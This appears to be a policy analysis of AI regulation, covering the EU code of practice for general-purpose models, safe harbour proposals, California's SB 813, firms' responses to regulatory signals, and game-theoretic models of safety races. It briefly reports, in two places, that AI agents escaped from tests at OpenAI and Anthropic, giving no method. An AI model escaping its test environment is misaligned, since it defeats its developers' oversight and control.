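The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fine for a breach is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

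The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its measures for developers include maintaining a safety framework and working out scenarios for severe risks.

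A company can show compliance by signing and following the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means", so they must persuade the Commission's AI Office that their own documents and safeguards are good enough.

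Lawyers disagree about how much protection the code of practice gives. *AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm UGGC Avocats, describes the benefit as a presumption of compliance, which overstates it. The Act grants a presumption of conformity to companies that follow official European standards, while following a code only helps a company demonstrate compliance. The briefing adds that the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that don't sign. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* is more cautious, noting that following the code alone does not guarantee compliance.

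The code also leaves signatories with questions of interpretation. Commitment 8 requires them to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each severe risk, and to give these people enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on how to interpret this one commitment, and it ends with a checklist and a list of priorities. It came out in October 2026, more than 15 months after the code, so companies that signed in 2025 to find out exactly what to do had to wait more than a year for this part of the answer.

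Suppose that a company is deciding whether to sign the code, and that the Act's duties cost the same either way. Demonstrating compliance through the code costs 2, plus 3 for measures that the company thinks go beyond the Act. Making its own case costs 4. If the Commission finds a breach, the company pays 20 in fines and hurried repairs. Signing costs 1 more at the outset, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a finding by more than 5 percentage points. If the company expects the extra measures to cost 8, signing must lower the chance by more than 30 points.

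### Who signed and who refused

On 9 September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The table shows how the twelve developers with published safety frameworks responded to the code and to the White House accord of that month.

| Developers | EU code | White House accord |
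|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft | Signed in full | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta, NVIDIA | Not on the list | Signed |
| G42, Magic, Naver | Not on the list | Did not sign |

Companies with similar complaints about the code made different decisions about signing it. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter and said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. Google signed the whole code but warned that it could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

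Companies that signed still faced questions from regulators. In November, the Commission questioned two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about escaped AI agents, and both are full signatories.

The code also affects companies that did not sign it. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the AI Office's first requests show that it expects providers to have signed the code or otherwise complied with its three chapters. If so, a company that refuses to sign still has to explain its compliance in the code's terms. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, so it can now also learn about a provider's shortcomings from sources other than the provider.

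### Inertia, certainty or fear of scrutiny

Inertia alone would produce few signatures, because a firm has to act to sign. Six of the twelve developers signed the code in full, and xAI went through it chapter by chapter. Meta stayed out of the code, but it was not inert, since it had published its own safety framework and signed the White House accord.

Inertia may still explain why so few companies joined late. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By 9 September, after the Commission had gained its power to fine, the list had only one new name, AI Studio Delta, and eight had disappeared, none of them a leading developer. The Commission gives no reason on its page, and some of the eight may have concluded that they don't provide a general-purpose model. Meta and NVIDIA had not joined, even though fines had been possible for five weeks. They may have made up their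 minds a year earlier, and five weeks is a short time to change course.

Firms' wish for legal certainty explains the signatures better. All the large signatories were on the list by April, months before the Commission could fine anyone, so they had time to build their compliance work around the code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported two days before enforcement began that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Signing adds little burden for a company whose practices already fit. xAI's decision can be read the same way, since it accepted the chapter closest to its own safety framework and rejected the ones it thought went too far.

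Some companies may have signed the code to avoid the stricter checks on non-signatories. Others may have refused because they feared scrutiny, since the code gives officials a detailed list of promises to inspect. Meta's choices partly fit this second motive, because the accord it did sign has no legal force. But refusing the code leaves Meta with the same legal duties and probably more questions from EU officials, so its objection to the code's content is at least as plausible an explanation. Meta may also have expected its open-weight models to make compliance harder, since a developer cannot easily monitor a model that anyone can download, but Mistral also releases open-weight models and it signed.

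The AI Office could help show why firms sign the code by publishing how many requests it sends to signatories and to other providers. If signatories receive as many requests as other providers, the code's main attraction is its instructions on how to comply.

Many more companies have signed another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission's first list had more than 180 signatories, according to Help Net Security. The two lists don't show which code is more attractive, because far more companies have labelling duties than train general-purpose models. But they suggest that companies will use an approved way to comply when the underlying duty is already law.

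### The American default and Ball's proposal

In the United States, apart from state laws such as California's SB 53, a developer that does nothing is subject to tort law and consumer-protection law. Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue for damages, and in a negligence case they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Consumer-protection law lets officials pursue unfair or deceptive practices. Neither specifies in advance which safety tests are enough, so a court decides that after something has gone wrong.

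*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary alternative. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get a safe harbour (legal protection for firms that follow a stated practice) against tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their systems. Other claims, such as those under consumer-protection law, would be unaffected.

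Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would also certify companies instead of individual models, because legal definitions of an advanced model go out of date quickly. Some earlier definitions would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. A certifying body could also help developers share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from sharing directly.

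The protection is worth more to some companies than to others. Suppose misuse has a 5% chance of costing a developer 200 in damages, the same odds and amount as the severe rule in the section on loss aversion. As in that section, a company that minimises its average costs would pay up to 10 for full protection, one that overweights unlikely losses would pay about 16.5, and a start-up that can lose no more than 50 would pay only 2.50. Ball's offer should therefore appeal most to the largest developers, whom he mainly wants to reach.

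### What California enacted

California came close to adopting this bargain. An early draft of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer with a certified model would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if someone sued it over an injury or damaged property, meaning the court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the other side proved otherwise. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his paper.

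Later versions dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI safety standards, which legislators then dropped too. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these organizations.

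A developer audited under a recognised standard gets very little legal protection. In a California lawsuit over harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show it to the court as evidence of care, but the court can still find the developer liable. This partly answers the Cato Institute's question about whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. Under the law, failing to meet one of these standards also does not create liability by itself.

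In the example above, where the average exposure is 10, an audit that costs 2 pays for itself only if it cuts expected damages by at least a fifth. No one can yet estimate that effect, because there are no designated organisations and no court has considered such an audit.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Together, the two laws may help buyers and courts tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

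Companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, at least a year before California's deadline for deciding what qualifies an auditor. A company could therefore hire an auditor that California later rejects. The law reduces this risk by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements.

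### Objections to safe harbours

The most serious objection is that a safe harbour moves the cost of accidents from developers to victims and weakens the incentive to prevent them. For example, a precaution costing 3 might lower the chance of the 200 loss from 5% to 3%. Under ordinary tort law, this saves the developer 4 on average, so the developer takes the precaution without a regulator requiring it. With full protection from tort claims, the precaution saves the developer nothing, so the developer takes it only if the certifier insists. How well the safe harbour prevents accidents then depends on the certifier's standard.

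Defenders can reply that tort law often fails to provide this incentive. The start-up that can lose at most 50 saves only 1 from the same precaution, which costs 3, so it doesn't take the precaution even though its customers and the public would be better off if it did. A certifier could require the precaution, but the start-up has little reason to seek certification, since the protection is worth only 2.50 to it. A voluntary safe harbour therefore tends to attract firms that already have enough incentive under tort law, rather than firms like the start-up.

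Certifiers may also compete for customers by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and SB 813 limits what auditors can accept from the companies they assess to reasonable market rates and bars payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest. These rules remove the crudest incentives for leniency, but auditors who want repeat business may still be reluctant to upset a client.

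An audit that finds problems could help someone who later sues the developer, especially if the company was slow to fix them. California's law offers no firm protection in return for an audit, so cautious lawyers may advise developers to wait until courts have shown how they treat these audits.

A stronger safe harbour could persuade more developers to accept outside checks, but it would take more compensation away from victims. Legislators could instead enrol large developers in the audit scheme automatically and let them leave. If 30% of developers would join if neither option were the default, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formulas predict that about 25% would join if they had to opt in, and about 42% would stay if they had to opt out. The estimate is based on students' answers to a questionnaire, and companies with lawyers and real money at stake would probably respond less to the default.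 Even so, an opt-out rule might raise participation without reducing anyone's right to sue.

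## How firms react to signals from government

A company deciding whether to join a voluntary code or seek a safe harbour has to guess how the related law will develop. It bases that guess on regulatory signals, which are actions or statements by public bodies that change what firms expect the law to be, such as a new bill, a draft standard or a regulator's first fine.

### Four kinds of signal

In the baseline model, a firm commits when p, the chance of a rule, exceeds (C − B) / S. C is the cost of committing, B is the benefit the commitment brings whether or not a rule arrives, and S is what the firm saves by having committed if one does. A signal can change p, or change S in any of three ways.

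| What the signal changes | Recent example | Effect in the baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rule | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Changes p |
| Content of the rule | Trahan outlines a stricter FRONTIER Act | Changes how much early work counts towards S |
| Date of the rule | EU postpones its high-risk duties | Changes what S is worth today |
| Odds of enforcement | The EU's AI Office sends its first requests for information | Changes the part of S that comes from avoided fines |

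Firms should make more commitments when a rule becomes more likely, although a higher chance of a rule can discourage firms that commit in order to keep a law from passing. An earlier date for the rule should also lead to more commitments, because the saving comes sooner and firms have less time to learn by waiting. A higher chance of enforcement increases the saving. It matters even when no new rule is expected, because a firm may have been ignoring a law that already applies to it.

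Signals about what a rule will contain can speed up a commitment or delay it. In the earlier example of committing or waiting, a firm that was sure a rule would come faced an average cost of 17 − 10m if it committed at once, where m was the chance that the rule matched its programme. Clear guidance raises m to 1 and lowers the cost to 7, so the firm commits. Suppose instead that the regulator only announces that guidance will appear in three months, and that the early benefit of 3 builds up evenly over the two years before the rule. If the firm waits for the guidance, it loses three months of that benefit, or about 0.4, which brings its cost to 7.4. Committing today is cheaper only if m is above 0.96, so the announcement gives firms a good reason to stop work until the guidance appears.

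Many government signals change what firms expect about both enforcement and the law's content. If the European Commission opens proceedings over the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, firms will expect more enforcement and learn whether officials think the AI Act covers incidents during testing.

### What managers say after reading about AI rules

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on American managers. According to an earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), the researchers recruited managers through SurveyMonkey in August 2019 and kept 1,245 of them, all from businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport.

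Every manager read that companies were starting to profit from AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation. Each of the other four groups read about one kind of rule instead:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
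- the approach of the federal agency that oversees the manager's own industry
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and bans on discrimination in hiring
- California's privacy law, which was about to take effect

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year, how they would divide an AI budget, and how important they found various ethical issues. The table shows how each group differed from the control group in the 2019 version.

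| What managers read about | Planned uses of AI | Budget share for AI strategy | Concerns that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI bill | Down 16% | Up 3 points | Safety |
| Their industry's agency | No significant change | Up 2.2 points | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing law | Down by more than 16% | Up 2.7 points | Safety, privacy |
| California's privacy law | Down, once the analysis includes all controls | No change | Safety, privacy |

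Managers in the study gave about 15% of the budget to strategy on average, so the 3-point increase raised that share by about a fifth. They took the money mainly from training employees and buying AI software. They also planned to hire more managers, but the total AI budget did not change significantly. In *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, their Brookings account of the published version, the researchers report that all four texts reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and none made them more concerned about layoffs.

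The reminder of existing law reduced managers' plans to use AI at least as much as a new bill did, even though it described duties that already applied to them. Government signals therefore seem to work partly by drawing attention to the law. Lee and colleagues suggest that managers were unsure how existing law applied to AI and became cautious when reminded of their liability.

The study also concludes that rules from a familiar agency deter managers less than a general AI law. This conclusion is less certain because the agency texts differed in tone. Transport managers, for example, read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, which was unlikely to deter them. They did not significantly cut their plans after reading any of the texts, while retail managers cut theirs by 23% to 28% after every one.

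The drop in planned AI use came mainly from firms with under $10 million in annual revenue. Larger firms reacted mostly to the reminder of existing law. Their managers then paid more attention to privacy and planned to spend more on strategy and hire more managers. This suggests that a lawsuit might affect the plans of the leading AI developers more than another bill would, although those developers are far larger than most firms in either group.

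The experiment measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they read a short text and did not follow up on what they did later. It compared four groups with the control group on 22 main outcomes, and about four of these 88 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. The rise in concern about safety is among the more reliable results because it appeared in all four groups. The control text also mentioned safety, so the mention alone doesn't explain the rise.

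Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about safety commitments. Most of the texts gave 2020 as the year the rules would take effect, so the researchers varied what the rules said and who would enforce them, but not how likely they were or when they would start. And the managers worked for companies that mostly use AI systems, not for developers that train the most advanced ones. Their main response was to plan, which takes few resources and is easy to reverse, so a firm waiting to see what the law will require would do the same.

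### A climate rule that never took effect

American climate policy provides evidence of what companies did, rather than what they said they would do. In June 2014, after several climate bills had failed in Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide emissions from coal and gas power plants. Lawsuits and a change of administration kept it from taking effect, so companies that changed their behaviour were responding to a signal.

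Hsueh (2019), in *Online Appendix for 'Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat'*, studied how fully the world's largest companies, as listed in the Fortune Global 500, reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project from 2011 to 2015. The project scores companies' climate reporting out of 100. Companies based outside the United States served as the comparison group because the U.S. regulatory plan did not threaten them in the same way.

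According to *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*, Hsueh's article for general readers in The Regulatory Review, American and foreign companies had roughly equal average scores until 2013, and the American ones pulled ahead in 2014. American companies also became more likely to report at all. Those with an executive responsible for climate change were about twice as likely to take part as those without one. Among companies that reported, having such an executive was associated with a score almost 14 points higher after the plan appeared.

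An executive with this job probably makes reporting cheaper, because the data and the staff are already in place. Suppose committing costs 8 for a firm with such an executive and 12 for a firm without one. With B at 4 and S at 20, the firm with the executive commits when p exceeds 0.2, and the other when p exceeds 0.4. A proposal that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 then leads only the firm with the executive to commit. But the post may also reflect concern the company already had, since companies that care about the climate are more likely to create it.

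Hsueh controlled for company size, natural gas prices and political conditions, and the results held when she compared only similar companies. The result on scores is still hard to attribute to the plan, because companies with climate executives reported more after 2014 regardless of their country of origin. A rule for American power plants is an unlikely reason for a company in Germany or Japan to report better. American and foreign companies may both have been preparing for the Paris climate agreement of December 2015. The greater willingness of American companies to report at all is better evidence that the plan mattered.

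Reporting emissions is also much cheaper than cutting them. Ramadorai and Zeni, economists at Imperial College London, found that from 2011 to 2015, the same years that Hsueh studied, companies steadily lowered their expectations of climate regulation and increased their carbon footprints. Both findings could be right if American companies' expectations fell less than others', or if companies reported more about their emissions without reducing them. The second possibility is a reason not to treat a longer AI safety report as evidence of safer development.

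### When governments send different signals

Large companies usually hear from several governments at once. IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* examined how American corporations respond to climate rules at home and abroad. The researchers expected attention and uncertainty to push companies towards gestures that show involvement and away from commitments that outsiders could hold them to. Companies with experience of both domestic and foreign regulation were indeed less likely to develop plans for reducing emissions than companies with experience of only one. The researchers conclude that having many regulatory initiatives can unintentionally make companies passive.

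The baseline model can produce the same result. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a rule at 0.5 and can choose between a detailed safety commitment and a vague one. The detailed commitment costs 10, brings a benefit of 4 and saves 20 if the rule comes, so it is worth 4 on average. The vague one costs 2, brings a benefit of 3 and saves nothing if the rule comes, so it is worth 1. Now suppose two governments favour different designs, a detailed commitment can fit only one of them, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to prevail. The average saving from the detailed commitment falls from 10 to 5, which makes it worth −1. The developer now chooses the vague commitment, although the chance of a rule has not changed.

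Other differences between the companies may explain part of the finding. A corporation that operates in several countries is probably larger and has more kinds of emissions to measure, which makes a single plan harder to write. The trade publication Trellis describes a related problem, in which companies subject to several climate regimes make commitments that no longer match their policy work and memberships.

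Investors can also push companies towards symbolic commitments. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 2,417 corporate announcements of emission reduction targets and found that share prices tended to fall in response, and fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible. The companies whose share prices fell furthest went on to cut their emissions the most, so investors seem to have recognised the serious targets and disliked the expense. Jiang and colleagues say companies set such targets anyway because the benefits arrive later, when climate regulation comes into force, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

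If AI investors react the same way, a serious safety commitment could have a negative B. With B at −2 instead of 4, the developer commits only if p exceeds 0.6 rather than 0.3, so the signal has to be much more convincing.

An American developer that sells in Europe faces mixed signals. The EU demands detailed risk management, California asks for a published framework of the developer's own design, and the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The climate study suggests that such a developer would publish a broad framework and avoid hard limits. METR's survey partly supports this, since only eight of the twelve frameworks it examined had conditions for halting development. But six of the same twelve companies signed the EU's code of practice in full, which is more than a symbolic step. The AI Act had already made the underlying duties law, so firms were mainly uncertain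 about how to comply.

### Companies that watch the regulator

A company may also care how well a regulator can check its work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies that develop AI safely only if they see that their regulator has invested in good vetting. The companies operate in a regulatory market, an idea Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a private regulator to show that they meet them. Ball's certifying bodies would work similarly, except that developers could choose whether to use them.

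In the model, two companies race to bring out a new AI capability worth 100, and safety precautions cost 1. In one of the paper's main examples, a company that skips the precautions works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Without effective vetting, two safe companies expect 49 each and two unsafe companies expect 30 each. But an unsafe company racing against a safe one expects 60, so both companies skip the precautions and end up worse off than if both had taken them.

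Good vetting can deter a company from skipping safety precautions. If the regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies and slows them to half the safe speed, an unsafe company racing against a safe one expects a payoff of about 44, less than the 49 it would get by being safe. With the same payoffs, the regulator has to catch more than about 41% of unsafe companies to deter a company whose rival is safe. At 30%, the company expects 52 from skipping the precautions, so it behaves as if there were no regulator.

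In Bova and colleagues' model, good vetting costs the regulator 1, and whether the regulator recovers that cost depends on how the government rewards it. Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for every unsafe company the regulator catches. Companies that see good vetting behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. It then stops investing in good vetting, and the companies go back to skipping precautions. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2 and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. A good regulator then keeps 0.2 after its costs, while a poor one ends up with nothing.

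This works only if the government can discover what a regulator has missed, so the state still needs its own experts. Even then, some regulators in the simulations did not invest in vetting. When companies drifted into always being safe, vetting no longer seemed worth the cost, and once regulators stopped vetting, unsafe development could return. A regulator that relaxes because every company is behaving well may be making the same mistake, because a company that is safe only under scrutiny looks the same as one that is always safe.

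In the model, a speech about AI safety changes nothing for companies unless officials also hire testers and buy tools. The model assumes companies can see the regulator's quality directly, but real companies have to infer it. A signal helps them do this only if a government that intends to act is much more likely to send it than one that doesn't.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of an enforced rule and will commit only if its estimate reaches 30%. A minister then promises tough action, which the developer would expect 90% of the time if such a rule were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. The promise should raise its estimate only to 22%. If the government instead funds a testing office, which the developer would expect 60% of the time if the rule were coming and 10% of the time if it were not, its estimate should rise to 60%, enough for it to commit.

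The committee vote for Utah's HB 286 was probably an easy signal to send, since legislators give up little by supporting a bill in committee. The bill later died. The requests for information from the EU's AI Office took more effort, since staff had to write them and will have to read the answers. They show that the office is active, though not that it could detect an unsafe model. The White House accord is a weaker signal about vetting because it gives no agency the job of supervision.

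The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on real companies. The model assumes that companies learn by copying successful competitors, but the paper acknowledges that large AI developers may plan further ahead.

### Expected law as an argument for bigger budgets

Government signals help employees who want their companies to fund safety work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often put other AI development ahead of responsible AI work. The review identifies four ways to win support for responsible AI work: making it easier, stressing long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and citing existing or expected law.

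The legal argument works particularly well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. This resembles Hsueh's finding about climate executives, since in both cases companies seem to need someone whose job is to act on the signal. Start-ups find it harder to support responsible AI work, so a signal that influences a large developer may have little effect on a small one.

According to the review, the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialised jobs and set aside money before anyone enforces a rule. But some of this may be symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts documents and committees that satisfy officials without changing how it works. The review cites Edelman's research on American personnel departments, whose procedures for complying with anti-discrimination law could become detached from real reform. Waldman later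 described the same pattern in privacy. Studies in finance, human resources and health care found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Vague laws encourage this because courts may accept a procedure as proof of care. California's SB 813, which lets developers offer an audit as evidence in court, could have a similar effect if the auditors' standards are weak. The reviewers recommend that regulators make companies show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of demanding longer reports.

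Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Employees who won a budget by citing the law may overestimate how much the argument mattered, since executives could have had other reasons to agree. The reviewers call for research on the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which may behave differently because of the pace and the stakes.

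### Why the studies disagree

*The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (2026) examines a change affecting shareholders' rights to submit proposals, which investors apparently read as a sign of unfavourable environmental policy to come. After the announcement, shares in high-emission companies lost 1.6% relative to their normal expected return. The companies spent more time engaging with stakeholders, but there was no evidence that they cut emissions, pledged to cut them or invested more in clean technology.

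Companies responded very differently to the Paris Agreement. Ramadorai and Zeni found that in 2016 companies raised their expectations of climate regulation and sharply increased their carbon reductions. The table lists these results with the others.

| Study | Signal | How companies or managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Text about AI rules | More concern about safety, more planning, less intention to use AI |
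| Hsueh | Proposed limits on power plant emissions | More climate reporting |
| IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute | Climate rules both at home and abroad | Fewer emission reduction plans |
| *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* | Change affecting shareholder proposals | More contact with stakeholders, no cuts in emissions |
| Ramadorai and Zeni | Paris Agreement | Larger cuts in emissions |

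The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Companies readily took easy steps such as planning, reporting and meeting stakeholders, so a study of reporting will tend to find that threats work, while a study of emissions often will not. The Paris Agreement is the exception because it was an open declaration by almost every government, whereas a change in shareholder rights is at most an indirect hint about climate policy.

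Beliefs about regulation explain only part of how companies responded to the Paris Agreement. Companies that regularly published emission targets reacted more strongly than others, although they revised their expectations about regulation less. They had plans ready, so they could probably act at a lower cost.

The studies also use "threat" to mean different things. The Clean Power Plan mainly made a rule more likely, while regulation both at home and abroad mainly made the content of the rules harder to predict. In the baseline model, a more likely rule encourages firms to commit and less predictable content discourages them, so the two findings are compatible.

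Finally, the effect of a signal depends on where p starts relative to each company's threshold. If a firm's threshold is 0.3, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.6 to 0.9 does not change its decision, but a smaller increase from 0.27 to 0.32 makes it commit. Two studies of the same signal could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one sampled companies near their thresholds and the other sampled companies far from them. Only a dozen or so developers publish safety frameworks, so the average response to any one signal may depend on two or three of them.

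## How rivals' choices change the decision

The few companies that train the most capable models respond to one another as well as to governments. In the baseline example, a developer should commit when the chance of a rule is above 0.3, and committing is worth 4 at a chance of 0.5. Now suppose safety testing delays the developer's releases, and a rival that skips testing uses the delay to take business worth 6. Committing is then worth −2, even though the chance of a rule is still 0.5. The table shows the developer's payoff for each combination of choices.

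| | Rival commits | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer commits | 4 | −2 |
| Developer abstains | 6 | 0 |

A developer gets 2 more by abstaining than by committing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both abstain and get 0, although each would get 4 if both committed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer commits on its own until the chance of a rule is above 0.6, so if a government signal raised it from 0.2 to 0.5, a developer without rivals would commit but these two would not.

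Both developers calculate correctly, and the business they fear losing is real. Loss aversion can also lead a company to copy its rival, but it plays no part in this case.

### Pledges with sanctions for breach

A regulator could break the deadlock by penalising every developer that takes risks. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that this can do harm, because some risks are worth taking and regulators cannot easily tell which.

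Their model is much like the race in Bova and colleagues' study of regulators, where cutting corners on safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Here the race lasts about 100 rounds, and safe development costs 1 a round. The developers share a market worth 4 a round, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000.

With a 60% risk of disaster, two safe developers earn about 51 a round each and two unsafe ones about 31. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 61 and leaves the safe one with less than 1, so both choose to be unsafe, the same dilemma as in the first table. With a 10% risk, two unsafe developers earn about 69 each, more than two safe ones, so both are better off taking the risk. The dilemma exists only when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that, developers tend to choose safety.

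Blanket sanctions slow down any developer that acts unsafely. When they are easy to impose and have a strong effect, they also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk races where it would have been beneficial. A regulator could limit sanctions to medium-risk races, but the risk of a new technology is often unclear until people use it widely.

Han and colleagues instead propose a voluntary pledge. Two developers may agree to act safely, and only a developer that breaks the agreement is sanctioned. A developer willing to pledge acts unsafely if its rival refuses, so the rival gains no head start by refusing. At a 60% risk, a refuser earns 31 whoever its rival is, while two pledgers earn 51 each, less a small deduction for making the agreement. At a 10% risk, refusers earn 69 and pledgers 51, so developers refuse openly and are not sanctioned.

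The same pattern appears in simulations where developers copy more successful ones. Most developers refuse to pledge when the risk is low, and most pledge and punish cheats when it is moderate. When sanctions are weak, some developers pledge and then cheat. The results are similar whether the other signatory or an outside institution imposes the sanction.

In this model, a pledge works because it is conditional. This makes the conditions that some AI companies have attached to their pause pledges look more reasonable. An unconditional pledge protects the public better if the company keeps it, but the company has little reason to do so, because a developer that stays safe against an unsafe rival earns almost nothing in the model.

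However, the model assumes that each developer can see whether the other has kept its word. It also counts only the developers' earnings, so "worth taking" means worth taking for them. A 10% chance of an accident might not be worth taking if the accident also killed bystanders.

### Why developers may ask for a rule

A law can replace the sanction. In the first table, a law requiring both developers to commit would raise each one's payoff from 0 to 4, so both should support it even though neither would commit without it.

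Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that work together. One company develops a general-purpose model to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Their joint revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the paper's formulas to an equal split of the revenue.

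| Minimum safety the law requires | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The requirement of 0.49 is below the safety level the two companies reach without any law, but it makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 even without help, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves the specialist with almost no profit. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone has this effect, and one just above 0.375 cuts final safety by about a quarter.

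Requirements on both companies double the final safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone. Once the developer had reached a safety level of 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.31 by adding 0.25 but only 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it would with no deal, so it would not start. The law acts as a commitment device, binding each company so that the other can rely on its promise. Each would pay up to about 0.06 for that, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

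Companies in the same supply chain can often write safety terms into their contracts, which weakens the case for a law between them. Antitrust law makes this harder for rivals, so the case for a law may apply better to them, although the paper does not model rivals.

This could explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act. The competing charge is that incumbents seek rules to burden smaller rivals. A company that wants to bind rivals of its own size needs penalties big enough to change their behaviour, which in the first table means an expected penalty for abstaining of more than 2. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny next to what a leading developer could gain from an early release, so the law probably binds rivals mainly through publicity. A company that wanted a commitment device would ask for stronger penalties, including for itself.

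The EU has postponed many duties on high-risk applications while keeping those on general-purpose models. If Laufer and colleagues are right, this is better than the reverse, because it keeps model developers from leaving the safety work to the companies that build on their models.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) casts doubt on the backfiring effect. In its economic model, minimum standards do not lower safety investment, whether they apply to the developer or to the firms that use its AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Very strict standards can still drive a developer out of the market.

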